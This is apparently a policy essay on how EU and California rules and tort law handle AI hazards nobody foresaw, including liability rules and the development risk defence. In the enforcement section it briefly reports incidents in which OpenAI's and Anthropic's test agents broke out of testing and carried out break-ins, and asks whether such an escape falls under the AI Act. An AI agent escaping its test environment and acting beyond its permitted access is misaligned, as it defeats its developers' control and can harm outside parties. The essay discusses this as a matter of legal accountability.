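Experts took nine months to draft the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. In a statement published with it, the chairs and vice-chairs recommended reviewing it at regular intervals, such as every two years, so that companies would know when to expect changes. They wanted to allow emergency updates "only in very rare and exceptional cases". On that schedule, a hazard discovered just after a review might not be added to the four named risks for more than two years.

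The wait matters less in Europe because the AI Office can alert companies to a hazard without changing the Code. Once the Office or its Scientific Panel publishes information about a hazard, every signatory has to take it into account in its next search. That could happen within days of a discovery. Companies don't have to conclude that the risk is systemic, but one that ignored the information would struggle to claim that it had searched properly.

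Somebody at the Office still has to notice the danger. The chairs complained in their 2025 statement that "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier", and called for a dedicated foresight unit. In June 2026, the European Commission appointed the Scientific Panel's 60 members for two-year terms, with a remit that includes systemic risk (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They are useful as independent advisers to the Office, but they are not employees whose main task is to watch for new hazards.

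The AI Act's first major amendment came into force in the summer of 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026). Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that rules for AI systems in sensitive areas such as education and migration will now apply from December 2027, and rules for AI in physical products from August 2028. The amendment doesn't seem to have settled whether the Act covers models still in testing, because European lawmakers were arguing about that in September.

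### Certainty against coverage

A company that could face a fine needs to know in advance what the law requires. With a closed list, its lawyers can check each project against the list. California's legislature valued this predictability, and told the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that a developer can apply before training a model.

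A closed list also limits what officials can do. Under an open duty, an official could say after the blackout that the developer should have identified the hazard, and most hazards look easy to identify in hindsight. An official who disliked a company could use an open duty against it at almost any time, because no search for hazards is ever complete.

Supporters of open duties can reply that the Code requires a developer to search for hazards but doesn't require it to find every one. An official can check whether the developer read the incident databases, spoke to experts and recorded why it rejected each candidate hazard, without deciding whether it should have predicted the blackout. Closed lists are also less certain than they look, because a court may have to decide whether oversight was "meaningful" and whether a contribution was "material" under California's list.

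The argument for an open duty is that it covers hazards the legislature cannot list because nobody has described them to it yet. The next severe incident may come from one of these. Supporters of closed lists can answer that much of this coverage exists only on paper, because a company can list many candidate hazards, reject them all in careful prose and satisfy an official who checks the documents. They can add that elected legislators, rather than companies or officials, should decide which dangers justify expensive duties.

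That last argument is persuasive for a duty to withdraw a product, because a false alarm can cost the company a great deal, but it is much weaker for a duty to report. California could require developers to report any incident in which a frontier model materially contributed to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, regardless of the route. This rule would be at least as certain as the present one, because staff would no longer have to decide whether the incident fitted a route. The state would learn about the blackout within 15 days of the developer discovering it, and legislators could then decide whether to add a route. But the rule would apply only after people had been killed or seriously injured, so somebody would still have to search for the hazard to find it earlier.

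### Enforcement in December 2026

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied to companies since August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could only engage with them informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. It has been able to compel them to comply since 2 August 2026. Developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the rules, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026).

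The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. For a developer with sales of $10 billion, that is $300 million, while the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million. Only California's attorney general can sue for it, and SB 53 gives no official the power to take a model off the market.

One lawyer, Barry Scannell, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office has no such power either. But the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, allows the Commission to keep a model off the market temporarily in urgent cases, even before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission must first make a preliminary finding that the company has broken the AI Act, which would be hard in the case of the blackout if the developer had searched properly and missed the hazard.

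The same regulation lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights and source code, as well as any access the company gives its own employees. The Commission must give a company at least 21 days to reply to preliminary findings against it. It can also reopen a closed case if the model's systemic risks in the EU change significantly, so the discovery of a new hazard can lead it to reopen an investigation that ended without a fine.

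The first big test concerns the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's test agents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

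The companies may argue that the Act doesn't apply. It exempts "research, testing and development" of models that are not yet on the market, though the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. Nobody has settled whether an agent's escape turns an exempt test into a real-world one.

The Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that the Commission would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He said the Act would need updating if the exemption did cover such incidents. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, argued that nobody can read the Act as creating "a regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

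Uuk's reading seems better for the break-ins themselves, since the exemption is for work that stays in the laboratory. The reading is less clearly right about what the companies failed to do beforehand. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but that would mean applying the Act to a test before anything had escaped. The Code asks signatories to manage risks throughout development, but it is voluntary, so breaking it doesn't in itself violate the Act.

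California avoided much of this dispute by including "development, storage, use, or deployment" in its definition of catastrophic risk and requiring reports on internal use. The European rules cover many more kinds of hazard, but under a broad reading of the exemption, they might not apply until a model is released. By then, a hazard like the one OpenAI's staff encountered in testing could already have harmed people outside the company.

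## Who should pay for harm that nobody foresaw

Fines under the AI Act and SB 53 punish a company but don't compensate the people its model has harmed. Those people usually have to sue under tort law, which decides when someone who causes harm must pay for it. Under one of its two main rules, negligence, victims can recover their losses only if whoever caused the harm failed to take reasonable care. Under the other, strict liability, they can recover their losses no matter how careful that person or company was.

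If nobody foresaw the harm, strict liability makes the developer pay. Under negligence, the victim will often bear the loss, because reasonable care doesn't normally include precautions against something nobody could have imagined. The rules may also differ in how well they prevent a second accident, and Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2019) argue in *Tort Liability and Unawareness* that negligence does this better.

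### How a court's standard could reveal a probability

A standard result in the economics of law is that strict liability and negligence lead companies to take the same precautions. Under strict liability, a company pays for all the harm it causes, so it takes every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Under negligence, a company that meets the court's standard doesn't have to pay, so it takes the same precautions if the court requires exactly those. But negligence costs more to run, since the court has to decide what care was reasonable and whether the defendant took it. It is therefore puzzling that negligence is the dominant rule in Anglo-American law.

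Chakravarty and colleagues suggest that unawareness helps explain this. Under both negligence and strict liability, a lawsuit over a new kind of accident makes other companies aware that the harm is possible. Under negligence, the court also sets a standard of care, which other companies can use to work out how likely the harm is. Under strict liability, the court only orders the defendant to pay, so other companies have to estimate the probability themselves.

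In the simplest model, a company can remove any share x of a risk at a cost of x². If the harm is z and its probability is δ, the total cost to society is x² + δz(1 − x), which is lowest when x = δz/2. A court that knows δ sets the standard at that level. Anyone who knows the standard and the size of the harm can then calculate δ = 2x/z. If the harm is 10 and the court requires companies to remove a quarter of the risk, the probability must be 2 × 0.25/10, or 5%.

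Reverse Bayesianism assumes that a discovery doesn't change the relative probabilities of the outcomes people already knew about. This assumption matters when an activity already carried a known risk, because the court's standard then reflects both the old harm and the new one. Suppose the old expected harm was 2, the new harm is 100, and the standard implies a total expected harm of 6.9. If the assumption holds, the new harm must have a probability of 5%, since 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 100 = 6.9. But if the discovery also showed that the old risk was twice as large as people had thought, the same total would imply a probability of only about 3%. Companies that assumed the old risk was unchanged would then spend too much on the new hazard and too little on the old one.

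The model makes some strong assumptions: only the company can take precautions, it can pay any damages, everybody knows what care costs and how well it works, both sides and the court learn the true probability from the lawsuit, and there are no safety regulators. Chakravarty and colleagues claim only that negligence is "more robust to unawareness", not that it is better overall. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2024) draw the same conclusion in the journal version, *Tort Liability and Unawareness*.

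### One accident among ten developers

Suppose ten developers each run a similar AI agent. Each agent has a 5% chance per year of causing $100 million in harm. A precaution costing $3 million a year per agent would prevent it, and is worthwhile because the expected harm is $5 million a year. But nobody has thought of the harm, so no developer takes the precaution under either rule.

After two years, one of the ten agents causes the harm. The agents have run for a combined 20 years with one accident, so the court and both sides estimate the chance at 5% a year for each agent.

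| | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the first loss | The victim, unless the court applies its new standard to the past | The developer |
| What the other nine learn from the case | The harm is possible, and the court requires the precaution | The harm is possible |
| How they learn the probability | They read the judgment | Each investigates, at a cost of, say, $1 million |
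| When they learn it | After the judgment, say in two years | After their own investigations, say in three months |

Each developer that goes without the precaution adds an avoidable $2 million a year to society's expected costs, so the nine add $18 million a year. If they wait two years for a court's judgment, the delay costs $36 million. If they investigate for themselves, they spend $9 million and the three-month delay costs another $4.5 million, for a total of $13.5 million. Waiting for the court is cheaper only if the judgment arrives within nine months.

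Under a negligence rule, developers could also investigate immediately. They would have good reason to, because the first accident makes the harm foreseeable and a court could hold them liable for the next one. If they investigated right away, the court's judgment on the first accident would add little. A negligence rule helps most when the court decides quickly and the other developers would otherwise do nothing.

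A judgment may also reveal less than it does in the model. US courts often use a test named after the judge Learned Hand, under which a defendant is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If the court finds that the $3 million precaution was necessary, other developers learn only that the probability is above 3%. A developer whose own version of the precaution would cost $4 million can't tell whether to take it unless the judge also states that the probability is 5%.

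### Paying to look for hazards

In the model, people discover the hazard by having an accident. AI developers can also look for hazards beforehand, for example through open-ended testing, and this favours strict liability.

Suppose each agent will be in service for five years, and a single search costs $1 million. The table shows what a developer can expect to pay over that time if nobody else discovers the hazard.

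| Rule | Doesn't search | Searches, finds the hazard and takes the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $25 million | $16 million |
| Negligence, if the court excuses unforeseeable harm | $0 | $16 million |

Under strict liability, finding the hazard saves the developer $10 million before the cost of the search, so the search is worthwhile if the developer thinks it has more than a 10% chance of finding a hazard this large. Under negligence, the developer is better off not knowing, and the victims bear the $25 million.

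A developer that has logged several surprises has some idea of the chance of another, and strict liability gives it a financial reason to act on that idea. Chakravarty and colleagues' model leaves out this advantage because its companies never suspect that they have missed anything. The researchers acknowledge that it may be more realistic to assume people know there are things they haven't thought of.

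Defenders of a negligence rule can reply that a court may treat searching for hazards as part of reasonable care and hold a developer liable for a hazard it should have found. This would restore much of the incentive to search, but the court would have to decide how much searching was enough, and the developer will usually know far more about that than the court.

Strict liability also has weaknesses. It gives a developer that finds a hazard no reason to tell its rivals, so ten developers may each pay for the same search. And a company that can't pay for all the damage from a catastrophe won't search hard enough to prevent one, because other people would bear part of the loss.

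### When the developer knows more than the court

A court can set the right standard only if it knows roughly how likely the harm is and what the precaution would cost. In the example, the court's 5% estimate comes from one accident in 20 years of operation. That record is consistent with a true probability anywhere from about 0.1% to 25% a year, and the precaution is worthwhile only above 3%. If the court sets the wrong standard, every developer that relies on the judgment repeats the mistake. The developers' own test results and usage records might give them a much better estimate, and strict liability lets them act on it without having to persuade a judge.

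Courts can learn from defendants how much care to require. Chakravarty and colleagues cite work by the economists Feess and Wohlschlegel in which a court observes the care that many companies take, some of them well informed, and gradually finds the right standard. The less informed companies then learn from that standard. But this takes many cases, and there are only a few frontier AI developers, whose models may change completely between cases.

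Franzoni (2021), in *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree*, finds that when companies and victims hold different beliefs about a risk, precautions depend on the company's beliefs under strict liability and on the victim's under negligence. Negligence is the better rule when the company thinks harm more likely than the victim does, and strict liability with extra damages is better in the opposite case. This result concerns honest disagreement, so it doesn't necessarily favour negligence when a developer has discovered a danger that the public hasn't heard of. Victims who are simply uninformed would probably change their minds if the developer told them what it knew.

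Franzoni (2015), in *Liability law and uncertainty spreading*, finds negligence preferable to strict liability when harms are correlated and there are many victims. A flaw in a widely used AI model can cause this kind of harm. Strict liability would put the whole uncertain loss on one company, while negligence can spread it across many people. This argument is reasonable for small losses but weak for deaths and serious injuries.

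### Cases that end without a judgment

If the two sides settle, the court sets no standard and other companies may never learn what the evidence showed. Several of the examples Chakravarty and colleagues use to illustrate growing awareness ended in settlements. Vietnam veterans who blamed the herbicide Agent Orange for their cancers settled with its makers for $180 million. Retired American football players settled with the National Football League for about $1 billion over brain disease caused by repeated head injuries.

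In both cases, precautions improved before the settlement. Dow Chemical announced that it would permanently stop making the herbicide component responsible for the toxicity, and the league announced new rules on concussion, each seven months before settling. The lawsuits may have prompted these changes, but the court's standard of care can't have, because the court hadn't set one yet. A suit under strict liability could have had the same effect.

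The blood bank case is a better example for negligence. In 1992, a Denver jury held a blood bank liable for negligently giving a patient blood contaminated with HIV. Over three decades, the risk of infection from a transfusion in the United States fell from about 1 in 2,500 units to about 1 in 1.47 million. But better tests and donor screening produced the improvement, and it is hard to separate the verdict's effect from the work of scientists and regulators.

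The states' suits against OpenAI could also end in settlements. A legislature that wanted other developers to learn from such cases could require the parties to tell a regulator the cause of the harm, its estimated frequency and the precaution that would have prevented it. The regulator could then publish this information even if the case settled. This rule would work equally well under strict liability, so a country needn't choose negligence to get the benefit Chakravarty and colleagues describe.

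### Europe's new rules on defective software

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, comes close to imposing strict liability. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (corrected from 9 December in the original text). It treats software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

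A victim doesn't have to show that the company was careless, but does have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely, though the company can try to rebut the presumption. According to the Directive's preamble, as published by the Council of the EU, a company can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect of its product, so a longer hazard list would not protect an AI developer.

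The Directive covers death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use for work at all. Families of people killed in the hypothetical blackout could claim under it, and so could a person whose dependence on a chatbot caused a recognised illness. It doesn't help companies recover their own losses, and people whose only loss was money, because AI agents rigged a market, would probably have no claim.

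It also exempts a manufacturer that never placed the product on the market or put it into service. The research model behind most of OpenAI's July break-ins might therefore have fallen outside the rules, even if it had injured someone. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents have intensified the debate about who should answer for harm during testing. The EU had withdrawn a proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive, and by October its lawmakers were divided over whether to revive such rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

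The Directive helps spread what courts learn. Member states must publish final judgments from their appeal courts and highest courts, and the Commission must collect them in a public database. But the database won't include settlements, and most judgments may not include a probability, because the court asks what level of safety people are entitled to expect.

### The defence for defects nobody could have discovered

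Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a company escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge was "not such that the defectiveness could be discovered". This development risk defence moves the Directive back towards negligence for harm that nobody foresaw.

The defence is narrow. Courts must judge it by the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not by what the company knew. A developer could not have used it for sycophancy in 2025, because researchers had already published work on the problem. The defect must also have been impossible to discover, so the defence fails if the developer skipped a known test that would have revealed it.

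For software, the relevant period can extend well beyond the release date. Under the Directive, a product remains within the manufacturer's control while the manufacturer can still update it, and under the preamble, the defence depends on knowledge during that period. In the blackout example, an engineer noticed a small surge a month before the disaster. The developer still controlled the model then, so it would struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered the problem.

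The preamble also states that a manufacturer should remain liable for harm if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. This makes it easier to show that an AI model was defective, but the preamble doesn't exclude such products from the defence. Courts will have to decide how this statement affects the defence.

The defence gives developers a strong reason to follow the research and run every established test, but much less reason to invent new ones. In the earlier example, a developer that can use the defence pays nothing for a hazard no existing method could reveal, but pays $16 million if it invents a method, finds the hazard and prevents the harm. Publishing a new method also makes the defence harder to use for every developer, including the one that published it. This is a particular problem in AI because the companies selling the most advanced models also do much of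 the research on how to test them.

The incentive to stay ignorant has limits. Companies also want to avoid scandals and trouble with regulators, and a developer can't know in advance that a court will accept the defence that nobody could have found the defect. This is difficult to prove, especially when the victim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence.

### What member states can change

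Member states can keep existing laws that make companies liable despite the defence if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They can also introduce new ones, but only for specific categories of product, and the measures must be proportionate and justified by the public interest. A country could therefore try to remove the defence for advanced AI models alone. It would have to explain the measure to the Commission and then wait up to six months for an opinion.

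Most countries seem likely to keep the defence. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers who follow the Directive from the defendants' side, found in September that most draft laws retained it. Finland will continue to exclude it, and Hungary limits it for medicines that patients take as instructed. Germany excludes it for genetically engineered products but not for AI. Its parliament passed the new law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). An AI developer could therefore be liable for an undiscoverable defect in Finland but not in Germany.

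Britain is reconsidering its own version of the defence. The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the law firm Freshfields reports that one question is whether the defence needs amending because companies can update software after selling it.

Supporters of a legal defence for unforeseeable harm argue that a company can't price in a risk nobody could know about, or easily insure against it, and that unlimited liability might discourage useful products. Opponents reply that somebody has to bear the loss, and that it should be the developer, which at least profits from the product and is better placed than its customers to look for the danger.

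A country could instead allow the defence only to AI developers that had seriously searched for unknown hazards. In the example, a developer that didn't search would expect to pay $25 million. One that searched would pay $16 million if it found the hazard and $1 million if it didn't, so searching would be cheaper either way. But a developer would pay least by searching and finding nothing, so the court would need evidence, preferably from somebody outside the company, that the search was real.
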